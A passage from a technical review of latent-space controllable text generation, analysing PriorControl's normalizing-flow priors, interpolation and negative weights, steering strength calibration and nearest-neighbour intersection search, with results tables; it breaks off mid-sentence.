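Suppose positive has a density of 0.3 and negative 0.1 at z, and the determinant is 0.5. The densities at x are then 0.15 and 0.05, so the ratio is still three to one. The flow preserves the ratio between two attributes' densities exactly at every point, however much it distorts the space. The order of densities at two different points can change, though, because their determinants usually differ. In the logarithm example, z = 0 is denser than z = −1, but x = 1 is less dense than x = 0.37. The paper acknowledges that a dense point in one space need not be dense in the other.

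"Intersection invertibility" follows from the same cancellation. Points where two attributes have equal density in the prior space correspond to points where they have equal density in the attribute space. However, the densest of these points in one space does not generally correspond to the densest in the other, and that point is the natural place to look for a text with both attributes. For example, two attributes might have two-dimensional Gaussians that differ only in z₁, with centres at −1 and 1. Their densities are equal along the line z₁ = 0 and highest on that line at z₂ = 0. If the flow leaves the first coordinate alone and takes the logarithm of the second, this point corresponds to x₂ = 1, but the densities along the corresponding line in the attribute space peak at x₂ = 0.37.

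The paper concedes that the centre of the intersection need not map to the centre in the attribute space. It still says that attributes "combine most tightly" where the two densities are equal. This is wrong for most such points, because far out along the line both densities are almost zero.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show more generally that an invertible change of representation can give points practically any ranking by density, which gives even less reason to treat the densest point as special. They were writing about anomaly detection, where many methods treat low density as a sign that data is unusual, but their argument applies equally to a method that treats high density as a sign of a good sentence.

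All three proofs also concern the density that the flow has fitted, and none shows that real positive sentences follow it. Papamakarios and colleagues prove that some flow can turn any well-behaved distribution into a Gaussian, but their guarantee covers one distribution at a time, while a shared flow must transform several at once. Suppose one attribute is spread evenly from 0 to 2 and another evenly from 1 to 3. Their densities are equal between 1 and 2, and any invertible function preserves this equality throughout that interval. Two different Gaussians on a line have equal densities at two points at most, so no single invertible function can make both attributes Gaussian. A perfect fit is probably impossible with eight overlapping attributes, and only experiments can measure how good the actual fit is.

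### Results for single attributes

The PriorControl paper ran the shared test with one attribute at a time. Its baselines include prefix-tuning and contrastive prefixes, a variant that trains the prefixes of competing attributes against each other. The paper lists GeDi twice, once retrained on the test's data and once with its original weights, trained on a larger dataset. With only one attribute, intersection search has no intersection to find, so it uses randomly chosen training sentences with the right label.

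| Method | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 80.0% | 70.6% | 93.2% | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| GeDi, retrained | 82.3% | 83.2% | 94.9% | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| GeDi, original | 88.4% | 90.8% | 95.4% | 134.1 | 76.5 |
| MUCOCO | 75.4% | 73.5% | 94.8% | 381.7 | 45.6 |
| Mix and Match | 82.8% | 75.6% | 96.9% | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Prefix-tuning | 81.6% | 82.4% | 88.3% | 20.8 | 42.5 |
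| Contrastive prefixes | 89.5% | 86.7% | 93.8% | 37.7 | 45.1 |
| LatentOps | 91.1% | 69.4% | 94.6% | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Intersection search | 92.5% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 46.2 | 66.7 |
| PriorControl | 97.1% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 54.3 | 62.0 |

PriorControl has the highest relevance for both sentiment and topic. Most of its improvement over intersection search comes from attributes that had been hard to control. Relevance rose from 85.9 to 94.3 per cent for positive texts and from 84.5 to 95.5 per cent for world news. If anything, the comparison favours intersection search, because its figures come from the best of several random selections of sentences for each attribute.

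The exception is detoxification, where PriorControl scores 90.7 per cent and beats only prefix-tuning and intersection search. The paper puts this down to the attribute space, which it reused unchanged and which had already done poorly on this task. This is plausible, since a flow only rearranges the vectors it receives, and the prefix network turns them into prefixes as before.

Three professional evaluators gave PriorControl an average of 4.13 out of 5 for having the right attribute, compared with 3.42 for intersection search and 3.28 for the original GeDi. They also rated its texts slightly more fluent than intersection search's, 3.61 against 3.47, although PriorControl had higher perplexity. On toxicity they disagreed with the Perspective API, rating PriorControl above GeDi, 4.38 against 4.08. Agreement among the evaluators was modest, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1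 is perfect agreement, so small differences in these ratings mean little.

### How well the Gaussians fit

The results in the table depend on the narrowed spread, so they don't show that the flow has captured the attributes accurately. A stricter test is to sample the fitted Gaussians at full spread. If the fit were perfect, the resulting vectors would be distributed like those of real sentences, and the texts generated from them should score about as well as texts generated from randomly chosen training sentences.

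They do for sentiment but fall about 8 percentage points short for topic, as the comparison with classifier guidance showed. World news drops from 84.5 to 70.2 per cent and business from 84.5 to 66.9, while sports and sci/tech hardly change. Perplexity nearly doubles, from 46 to 85. So at full spread the flow often produces vectors unlike those of real sentences. The separate cluster in the world-news cloud may be part of the reason, because a continuous invertible function cannot map two detached pieces to one Gaussian without leaving some probability in the gap between them. This would not explain the drop for business, which the paper suggests may be due to a poor density estimate.

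The fitted Gaussians are nearly round, with spreads between 0.73 and 0.89 across all attributes and dimensions. The positive and negative centres differ by only 0.2 per dimension on average, but over 768 dimensions that puts them at least 0.199 × √768, or 5.5, apart, which is more than six times the largest spread. Fewer than one in 1,000 draws from the positive Gaussian would land closer to the negative centre than to their own. Yet at full spread, 21 per cent of the texts meant to be positive failed the sentiment classifier. Overlap between the two Gaussians cannot explain that many failures, so the cause must lie in the fit, in the prefix network and GPT-2, or in the classifier that scores the texts.

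Another puzzle is that narrowing the spread makes the texts more relevant and more fluent. Le Lan and Dinh note that nearly all the mass of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian lies close to a sphere of radius √D, where D is the number of dimensions, even though the density is highest at the centre. In PriorControl's prior space, a sample at full spread lies about 22 units from the centre of its Gaussian, give or take less than one, while a sample with λ = 0.6 lies about 13 units away. If the fit were right, almost no real sentences would lie that close to the centre. GPT-2 therefore generates better text from points that are untypical of real sentences.

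This leaves open how much of the improvement is due to the flow. One could fit a Gaussian to each attribute directly in the attribute space, narrow it in the same way and see whether relevance rises as much. The paper does not compare against this simpler method.

### Other invertible models

The PriorControl paper justifies using a normalizing flow by claiming that no other popular generative model gives a one-to-one map between data and a simple distribution. It argues that a diffusion model links each data point to an uncertain point because diffusion adds random noise, and that a GAN maps only from noise to data.

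The claim about diffusion was out of date when the paper made it. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) had shown that the probability flow equation, the deterministic equation behind LatentOps's sampler, can be solved in one direction to turn a data point into a noise vector and in the other to recover the data point. The 2020 paper used the equation to compute exact likelihoods and to interpolate between images. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) adopts it because translating one image into another requires a one-to-one map.

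Flow matching, a more recent relative of diffusion, also learns a differential equation. *LaDiR* (2025) uses it in the latent space of a text autoencoder. Its training draws a straight path from a clean vector z₀ to a noise vector ε and teaches a network to predict the velocity along it:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{dz_t}{dt}=\varepsilon-z_0$$

To generate, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities back to a clean vector. *AURORA-LM* (2026) applies the same technique to sequences of text vectors and decodes them with a frozen decoder. In principle, either system could also run its equation in reverse, from a clean vector to noise.

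A computer solves such equations in finite steps, so running them forward and then backward doesn't return exactly to the starting point. *EDICT* (2022) traces the error in the usual procedure to a noise estimate taken at the wrong step, and removes it with coupled updates that resemble coupling layers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) takes 20 steps and finds that the error slightly smooths its images. *There and Back Again* (2024) reports that the recovered noise contains correlations and so isn't truly Gaussian. *Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (2026) cites a proof that in high dimensions small changes to the noise almost inevitably cause large errors in the result. All four papers deal with images, so these problems might be milder for a vector of 768 numbers. A coupling flow avoids the step error because its inverse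 is exact up to rounding.

A better reason than invertibility for PriorControl to use a flow is that training can control where each attribute's sentences land. The probability flow equation normally maps all the data to one common Gaussian, and *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* notes that, for a given noising process, the data alone determine where each point ends up. Positive sentences would occupy some region of that Gaussian, but the region could have any shape. A coupling flow can learn many different arrangements, and its likelihood is easy to compute, so it can be trained to map each attribute to a separate Gaussian.

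### Flow-based autoencoders for text

Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2023) used nearly the same design for finer distinctions than sentiment or topic. In *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks*, they attached a flow to an autoencoder made of BERT and GPT-2. They trained the autoencoder to reproduce short explanatory sentences such as "animals require food for survival", then froze its weights and trained only the flow. The attributes are words in particular grammatical roles, such as "animal" as the one who acts or "require" as the verb. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* presents this work in full.

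The thesis compares an unsupervised flow, which maps all sentences to one standard Gaussian, with a supervised flow, which gives each attribute its own Gaussian. PriorControl also uses one Gaussian per attribute, but in the thesis the centres come from the autoencoder and the variance is set by hand to 0.4 instead of being learned.

The gains in separation are small. A nearest-neighbour classifier that had to identify a sentence's agent as human, animal, plant or "something" was 97.9 per cent accurate with the supervised flow, 93.8 with the unsupervised flow and 97.2 with Optimus, an established text VAE built from the same two models. For verbs the figures were 92.2, 86.9 and 91.1 per cent. Large gains were hardly possible, because an invertible function neither adds nor removes information and can only rearrange the vectors so that simple methods work better on them.

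The arrangement did affect the sentences generated between two given ones. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", Optimus produced "humans produce small amounts of consumer food" and "humans eat plants for food", whereas every step with the supervised flow kept the verb "require". The thesis measures smoothness as the ratio of the distance between the two end sentences to the total distance covered along the way, so a higher score means a more direct path. The frozen autoencoder scored 0.259 by itself, 0.251 with the unsupervised flow and 0.282 with the supervised one. Mapping everything to a Gaussian therefore brought no benefit on this measure unless the flow was trained with labels.

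The thesis also decoded 100 vectors for each acting word and found that 86 to 100 per cent of the sentences still contained the word. It calls this a test of invertibility, but the flow is invertible by construction, so the check measures the whole chain, including GPT-2's ability to express what the vector encodes.

More recent work uses flows themselves to generate text. *Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows* (2025) turns each token into a vector and models the resulting sequence with a flow. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) similarly models "continuous thoughts", vectors that replace written reasoning steps inside a language model, and cites exact likelihood as an advantage of the flow. The same mathematics applies to any collection of vectors, including a generator's hidden activations.

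### Data requirements

PriorControl needs roughly equal amounts of data for every attribute because the attributes all share one flow. If one attribute has far more sentences than the rest, the determinant term adapts to that attribute, and the others need more training steps.

Like the autoencoder it builds on, the method does poorly with only a few sentences per attribute. This is unsurprising, since the centre and spread of a single attribute already take 1,536 numbers, and the flow has its own weights to learn. LatentOps worked with 200 labelled sentences per class because its small classifier has to learn only a boundary between classes, not a density.

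The PriorControl paper suggests taking labelled sentences from datasets for style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* generates extra examples instead. It averages the vectors of two sentences that share an attribute, varies the result at random, decodes it, and keeps the new sentence only if an automatic parser finds the attribute in it. For sentiment or topic, a classifier would have to replace the parser, and the flow would then learn a density that includes the classifier's mistakes.

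## Interpolation, negative weights and the strength of control

PriorControl gives every attribute a Gaussian with a known centre and spread, so a program can adjust how strongly a text expresses an attribute by choosing where in the prior space to sample and how widely. The weight α moves the sampling point along the line through the centres of two opposed attributes, such as positive and negative. The spread λ scales the random part of each sample, which determines how far the samples scatter around that point.

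### Mixing two Gaussians

Let z₁ be a random draw from the Gaussian of the wanted attribute, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and let z₂ be an independent draw from the Gaussian of its opposite. A weighted mix of the two is again Gaussian:

$$\alpha z_1+(1-\alpha)z_2\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(\alpha\mu_1+(1-\alpha)\mu_2,\;\;\alpha^2\sigma_1^2+(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_2^2\big)$$

At α = 1 the program samples only the wanted attribute, and at α = 0 only its opposite. Interpolating between these values moves the mean evenly from one centre to the other, but the variance also changes. If both standard deviations are 1, the variance at α = 0.5 is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because independent deviations partly cancel when averaged. Samples from the middle therefore come from a narrower region than samples from either end.

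The formula also works for α above 1. At α = 1.2, the weights are 1.2 and −0.2, and the centre of the mix lies beyond μ₁, on the side away from μ₂. The negative weight thus shifts sampling away from the unwanted attribute, much as DExperts does by subtracting an anti-expert's scores. However, the variance contains the square of this weight, so the unwanted attribute still adds randomness to the mix.

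### A small example

*Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* illustrates negative weights in one dimension. The wanted attribute is N(0, 1) and the unwanted one is N(1.5, 1). Their densities are equal at 0.75, so the wanted attribute is more likely at every point below 0.75. Of the samples drawn from the wanted Gaussian, 77.3 per cent fall in this region. Moving the sampling centre from 0 to −0.2, away from the unwanted attribute, raises the share to 82.9 per cent. Keeping the centre at 0 and reducing the standard deviation to 0.8 raises it almost as much, to 82.6 per cent.

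The shifted Gaussian in this example keeps a standard deviation of 1, which the mixing formula would not. To put the centre at −0.2, α has to be 1 + 0.2/1.5, or about 1.133. The variance is then 1.133² + 0.133², or about 1.30, and the share on the right side of the boundary is only about 79.7 per cent. More than half of the gain is gone. The paper does not make this calculation, which gives the following for other weights:

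| α | Centre | Variance under the formula | Share under the formula | Share if the spread stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| 1.133 | −0.20 | 1.30 | 79.7% | 82.9% |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 2.50 | 82.9% | 93.3% |
| 2 | −1.50 | 5.00 | 84.3% | 98.8% |

Under the formula, the share cannot exceed 85.6 per cent however large α becomes, because the noise eventually grows as fast as the shift.

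If the program uses the same random numbers for both samples and the spreads are equal, the spread doesn't change, because the noise terms add up to αε + (1−α)ε = ε. Another option is to shrink the noise after mixing. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, derive the correction for any number of samples from one Gaussian. The covariance of the mix is the original covariance times the sum of the squared weights, so they divide the random part by the square root of that sum. Dividing by 1.14 here restores the 82.9 per cent.

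PriorControl's experiments seem to follow the example rather than the formula, since the paper describes them as moving the sampling centre by "a distance of 0.2" with λ at 0.6.

### The example and the fitted space

The two centres in the example are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The centres of the fitted positive and negative Gaussians are almost seven standard deviations apart, with a gap of at least 5.5 and standard deviations near 0.8. The paper does not repeat the example's calculation with these numbers, but doing so gives a share of about 99.97 per cent even at full spread, so there is practically no overlap for a negative weight to remove.

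Overlap also cannot explain why the errors at full spread are nearly all in texts meant to be positive. The example is symmetric, so negative texts should fail about as often, but 99.1 per cent of them pass. PPLM does not use the flow but shows the same imbalance, with 97 per cent for negative texts and 63 per cent for positive, as does Mix and Match, with 99 and 63. Much of the problem may therefore come from outside the flow, perhaps from the short openings. LatentOps, however, did slightly better on positive texts than on negative ones.

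### Narrowing the spread

The PriorControl paper measured how sentiment changes as λ varies in steps of 0.1. For comparison, the last column shows the share from the one-dimensional example.

| λ | Negative | Positive | Perplexity | Distinctness | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.1% | 78.7% | 85.0 | 64.9 | 77.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 64.9 | 64.2 | 82.6% |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 94.3% | 53.9 | 62.0 | 89.4% |
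| 0.4 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 45.1 | 60.0 | 97.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 37.1 | 54.9 | 99.9% |
| 0.0 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 34.3 | 49.9 | 100% |

The positive column follows the example quite well, and the paper treats this agreement as support for its account of interference between attributes. But given how far apart the fitted Gaussians are, the agreement is probably a coincidence of choosing 1.5 for the gap.

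As the parameter falls from 1.0 to 0, relevance and fluency improve throughout, while distinctness declines, slowly at first and then faster. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.6 raises positive relevance by nearly 16 points and reduces distinctness by 3, whereas lowering it from 0.4 to 0 raises positive relevance by less than one point and reduces distinctness by 10.

Narrowing also changes the distribution the program samples from. Multiplying a Gaussian's standard deviation by λ gives a density proportional to the original raised to the power 1/λ², so λ = 0.6 corresponds to a power of about 2.8. GeDi's exponent ω sharpens in the same way, and in both cases the result is no longer a sample from p(x|a). At λ = 0 only the distribution's centre remains. Every positive text then comes from the same latent vector and the same prefix, and the texts differ only because of their openings and GPT-2's random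 sampling. This is in effect prefix-tuning with a prefix found in another way. It reaches 99.9 per cent on both sentiments, where ordinary prefix-tuning averaged 81.6 per cent. A well-placed single point does surprisingly well on this test, and because it scores best, the test may reveal little about the distribution.

### What negative weights added

In the single-attribute test, pushing away from the opposite attribute raised sentiment relevance by 2.6 points, to 99.7 per cent, topic relevance by 1.9 points, to 97.8, and non-toxicity by 5.0 points, to 95.7. For each topic, the program moves away from a point between the other three topics. Nearly all of the sentiment gain came from positive texts, whose relevance rose from 94.3 to 99.5 per cent. Relevance for business, the weakest topic, rose from 90.2 to 94.0.

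Unlike narrowing, the shift barely affected the other measures. Perplexity went from 54.3 to 54.6, and distinctness stayed at about 62. Reaching a similar level for positive texts by changing λ alone would require a value of 0.4 or less and would reduce variety somewhat.

The test has 175 texts per attribute, so the improvements for positive and for non-toxic each amount to only about nine texts. The improvement for positive is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one for non-toxic might be, since it is a little under two standard errors.

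It is also unclear how far the sampling point moved. If 0.2 is the total distance in the 768-dimensional space, the shift is less than 4 per cent of the gap between the positive and negative centres, and it seems tiny given that samples lie about 13 units from their own centre. If the shift is 0.2 in every dimension, the total distance is 5.5, about the same as the gap. That would correspond to an α of about 2, whereas the paper describes it as "slightly larger than 1". The result is encouraging on either reading, but anyone repeating it would have to try both.

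### Turning the dial from one attribute to the other

For α between 0 and 1, the paper kept λ at 1 and counted how many texts had each of the two opposed attributes. Here α is the weight on negative or on toxic, the opposite of what detoxification aims for. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the predicted share of mixed samples that land closer to the negative centre than to the positive one, with the centres 5.5 apart and a standard deviation of 0.8.

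| α | Negative texts | Toxic texts | Samples closer to the negative centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.2% | 79.5% | 99.97% |
| 0.8 | 93.5% | 56.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 49.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.6 | 77.7% | 44.2% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 66.4% | 31.7% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 49.7% | 23.6% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 38.1% | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 26.5% | 13.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.0 | 13.7% | 7.4% | 0.03% |

The generated text responds gradually to changes in the interpolation weight α, which makes intermediate settings possible. If the text depended only on which centre was nearer, the change would be far more abrupt, almost like a switch. Equal weights give two thirds negative texts and one third toxic ones, so the midpoint isn't neutral. The texts split evenly near α = 0.4 for sentiment and 0.7 for toxicity.

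The paper states that once α passes the point where the two densities are equal, the attribute with the larger weight is "guaranteed" to be the more powerful one in the latent space. With nearly equal spreads, that point is close to 0.5, yet only 44 per cent of the texts are toxic at α = 0.6. The guarantee applies to the fitted densities at the centre of the mix, not to the scatter around that centre or the text that GPT-2 writes.

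Both measured columns fall at every step, but unevenly: toxicity drops by 1.6 points between 0.4 and 0.3 and by 8.9 points in the next step. The paper says the relation is not strictly monotonic and attributes this to the Jacobian determinant, which allows a lower density at some points during training in exchange for a better overall shape. But the determinant does not change the ratio between the two attributes' densities. With equal spreads, the logarithm of that ratio rises linearly with α in both spaces.

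The irregularities must therefore come from something other than the ratio. The path between the centres may cross regions where few real sentences lie, giving the prefix network vectors unlike those it was trained on. Sampling error is another possible cause. Positive texts at full spread score 86.3 per cent at the end of this interpolation and 78.7 per cent in the test of λ, with the same attribute and settings. With 175 texts in each, a difference that large could arise by chance, so changes of a few points mean little.

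### When the point leaves the data

The PriorControl paper allows a negative weight only as long as the sampled points are "still within their distribution". Work on images shows how much leaving the distribution can damage the output. Bodin and colleagues took 1,250 pairs of photographs, each pair from the same class, and converted them into the Gaussian noise vectors from which the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 would produce them. They then interpolated between the vectors in each pair. With plain linear interpolation, which shrinks the variance, a classifier recognized the right class in 3.9 per cent of the resulting images. With their correction for the shrinkage, it did so in 67.4 per cent.

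Bodin and colleagues also gave the generator a vector with the most likely length but with all its entries equal, and the image failed, so a likely length does not guarantee a usable image. The centre of the Gaussian failed too, although it has the highest density.

PriorControl's texts, by contrast, become more fluent towards the centre. The difference probably comes from training. An image generator of this kind is trained to start from complete noise vectors, none of which resemble the centre. PriorControl's prefix network was trained on encoded sentences, and the inverse flow may well map the centre of an attribute's Gaussian to something close to an average sentence with that attribute. The image results are therefore a reason to check mixed vectors, but they don't show that mixing will fail in PriorControl.

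Correcting the length creates a problem for graded control. *Principled Interpolation in Normalizing Flows* (2020) shows that rescaled points are no longer evenly spaced along the path, so equal steps in the weight no longer produce equal steps in the mix.

Interpolating a language model's weights has a similar limit. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B for each of five attributes, one for each extreme, and added the two weight updates, scaled by α and 1 − α. The generator was not frozen, but the formula for the centre is the same. As α went from 0 to 1, all five attributes rose smoothly. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly linearly, while sentiment and humour levelled off towards one or both ends. The trend continued outside that range, down to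 about −1 and up to about 2, so negative weights worked here too. Beyond those values the scores became unpredictable and perplexity rose sharply.

### Too much strength

Much of the recent evidence comes from activation steering, which adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the model's hidden states as it generates text. The multiplier corresponds to α. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the multiplier's effects for a simplified model in which a concept is a set of words, and tested the predictions on eleven language models.

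As the control strength increases, the probability of the concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words peaks and then falls as a few words come to dominate. Near zero strength, the loss in predicting ordinary text rises with the square of the strength. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so a slight push in any direction barely raises it, but doubling a small push roughly quadruples the increase. At very high strength, the added vector outweighs everything else and the output no longer depends on the prompt. A model pushed that hard towards joy favours words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" whatever the question was.

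The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. In some cases, the concept became rarer again at high strength because the most likely next token had become a dash or a full stop. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the text visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that expresses the concept most without exceeding a fixed loss of quality.

A common explanation for the damage is that strong steering pushes hidden states away from those the model normally produces. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its analysis that a state becomes less usable the further it moves from the usual region. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any real prompt could produce. But even a tiny, harmless shift would nearly always produce such a state, because prompts can be listed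 one by one while hidden states vary continuously. The theorem does not measure how far the state has moved, which is what matters for the damage.

The shape of the path between hidden states also affects the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving hidden states in a straight line from one answer to another took the model's behaviour far from its normal pattern, whereas following a curve fitted to real states took it through neighbouring answers in order. Days of the week form a cycle, so a straight line fits them especially poorly, and the problem may be smaller for sentiment.

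The strength of control also depends on how often the program intervenes. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered a random half of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and kept more than 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. On a smaller model, perplexity and repetition rose with the share of steered tokens. The best strength per token rose as they steered fewer tokens, so a value of α is hard to interpret without the share of tokens steered.

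### Asking for a particular degree

Adjusting PriorControl's control setting changes how many texts are negative. The evaluation did not test whether it also makes each text slightly more negative, as a user asking for mild criticism would want. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering towards a broad concept usually preserves fluency and instruction following, while steering the manner of expression often reduces one or the other.

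*SENSESHIFT* (Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely models could match a requested degree of sentiment. A model had to replace one sentence of a story or review with one that had a given sentiment score between −1 and 1, as measured by VADER, a rule-based scorer. With activation steering, the correlation between requested and actual sentiment ranged from about 0 to 0.18. Prompting a model with 120 billion parameters reached 0.79 on stories, and so did SenseShift, a text-filling network with 395 million parameters trained on sentences labelled with their scores.

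This is weaker evidence against steering than it seems, because Masoudian and colleagues steered only models of up to 3 billion parameters. Prompting the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave 0.15 on stories, no better than steering it. SenseShift was also trained on scores from the tool used to evaluate it. Strongly negative targets were the hardest for all the leading systems, and Masoudian and colleagues note that very negative sentences were rare in the training data.

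A steering coefficient has no natural unit, so researchers can also measure the effect of different strengths and choose the one that gives the effect they want. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Persona Dosing* for seven traits, including sycophancy and humour. They ran a steered model at several strengths on ten questions per trait, had another model score the answers from 0 to 100, and fitted a curve of score against strength that never falls. To get an average score of 60, the program looks up the strength at which the curve reaches 60. Because the curve cannot fall, it smooths over small reversals of the kind that chance produces.

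On ten new questions per trait, the average scores missed their targets by 4.7 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. For sycophancy in Qwen3 8B, targets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced scores of 13, 37, 56 and 81. These errors count only the combinations of trait and target within the range that the calibration curve covered, which were 14 to 22 of the 28 for each model. The targets are averages over many answers, so a single answer can be far from the target.

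The strength needed to reach the same score varied by trait. In a further-trained version of the Qwen system, a score of 60 required a setting of 1.22 for "evil", 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. Jin and colleagues measure the curve again whenever they retrain the steering network. They also found that coherence needs a separate check. They chose the strongest settings that kept average coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions, but on new questions it stayed at least that high for one of three traits in Llama 3.1 8B, two in Qwen3 8B and all three in Gemma 3 4B.

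## Finding text that has several attributes at once

The centre of a single attribute's distribution is a good place to sample, and PriorControl's texts improve as the samples move towards it. For two attributes, a point between their centres is useful only if texts with both attributes lie near it. Methods that join or average prefixes rely on such a point, as does adding several steering vectors to a generator's hidden states.

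The midpoint between two attributes' means can fall where there are no sentences. Suppose that, on a line, the sentences with attribute A lie at 0, 0, 1, 1 and 10, and those with attribute B at 11, 12, 12 and 13. The means are 2.4 and 12, so the midpoint is 7.2, which is 2.8 units from the nearest sentence. The attributes are closest between 10 and 11, but A's mean is far from there because only one of its five sentences is at 10. The plots by Gu and colleagues show the same pattern for sports news and the two sentiments.

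### Searching among nearest neighbours

Intersection search, their remedy, ignores the centres and looks for a point that has close neighbours from every wanted attribute. It works as follows:

1. Draw random points in the attribute space. For each one, measure the distance to the nearest sentence of every wanted attribute, and keep the 1,000 points with the smallest average distance as candidates.
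2. For each candidate, find the K nearest sentences of every wanted attribute, with K = 200, and average each group.
3. Move the candidate to the weighted mean of these averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the candidates have moved 15 times.
5. Keep the 10 candidates that ended up closest to their neighbours and pick one at random.

The program then adds a little noise to the chosen vector and turns it into a prefix. It needs to run the search only once for each combination of attributes. In symbols, steps 2 and 3 move a candidate h to

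$$h'=\frac{\sum_t \omega_t\,m_t(h)}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

where m_t(h) is the mean of the K sentences with attribute t that lie nearest to h, and ω_t is the weight of that attribute.

In the example, suppose K is 1 and the search starts at the midpoint, 7.2. The nearest sentence of A is at 10 and the nearest of B is at 11, so the candidate moves to 10.5. Its nearest neighbours are still 10 and 11, so it stays there. Larger values of K move the result closer to the midpoint. The search settles at 8.5 for K = 2, at 7.8 for K = 3 and at 7.5 for K = 4. Once K covers all the sentences, the search returns 7.2 again, so averaging the centres is the special case in which every sentence counts as a neighbour.

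With positive weights, the search cannot cycle, because no step increases the weighted sum of each attribute's mean squared distance from the candidate to its K neighbours. Moving the candidate to the weighted mean minimises this sum for those neighbours, and choosing the nearest neighbours again cannot increase it. The search may still stop at a local minimum, so it helps to start from many candidates.

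A negative weight moves the candidate away from an attribute. Suppose an unwanted attribute has a sentence at 9 and a weight of −0.5, while A and B have weights of 1. The candidate then moves to (10 + 11 − 4.5)/1.5 = 11 instead of 10.5. The argument about convergence doesn't hold with negative weights, and if the weights add to almost zero, dividing by their sum moves the candidate far from all the data. All the weights that Gu and colleagues list for their main test are positive.

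The search also returns a point when there is no overlap. Without the sentence at 10, it would settle at 6, in the middle of an empty stretch. The large distances to the neighbours would show this, but step 5 only ranks the candidates and sets no limit on distance.

Gu and colleagues varied K from 1 to 5,000 in the shared test:

| K | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
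| 5,000 | 70.5% | 67.9% | 88.2% | 75.5% |
| 1,000 | 75.7% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 80.7% |
| 500 | 83.5% | 81.5% | 90.5% | 85.2% |
| 200 | 86.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 87.4% |
| 150 | 79.2% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 84.0% |
| 50 | 78.4% | 78.5% | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 71.5% | 91.2% | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 77.7% | 91.1% | 85.0% |
| 1 | 63.1% | 80.9% | 92.4% | 78.8% |

At K = 5,000, the search averages every sentence and does slightly worse than joining separately trained prefixes, which reached 77.2 per cent. At K = 200, it uses 4 per cent of the positive reviews and 8 per cent of the sports reports, and average relevance is 12 points higher. With very few neighbours, individual sentences decide the outcome, even if they are odd or mislabelled. In the example, the search with K = 1 would settle at 10.5 even if the sentence at 10 had the wrong label.

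The table supports searching over averaging, but it does not show that K = 200 is the best value in general. Relevance falls by more than 3 points between K = 200 and K = 150 and then recovers at K = 3, which suggests that small changes in K can send the search to a different region. If Gu and colleagues chose the weights for K = 200 and kept them for the other values, the comparison also favours 200.

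### Two ways to combine Gaussians

PriorControl goes back to averaging, but in the prior space, where the attributes have nearly round Gaussians of similar size. For two such Gaussians, the midpoint of the centres is where their densities are equal and as high as possible, so the failure in the example cannot occur there. The first method samples from the weighted mix

$$\tilde z\sim\mathcal N\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i,\;\sum_i(\alpha_i\sigma_i)^2\Big),\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

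and maps the result back to the attribute space. This requires no search, and the samples come from a continuous region instead of ten candidates.

The second method starts from these samples and climbs towards higher density. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* states the goal as

$$\max_z\sum_i\alpha_i\log\pi(z\mid a_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi(z\mid a_i)=\pi(z\mid a_j)\;\text{ for all } i,j$$

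For three attributes, the constraint consists of two equations, so the points that satisfy it form a surface with 766 of the original 768 dimensions. The program follows the equation

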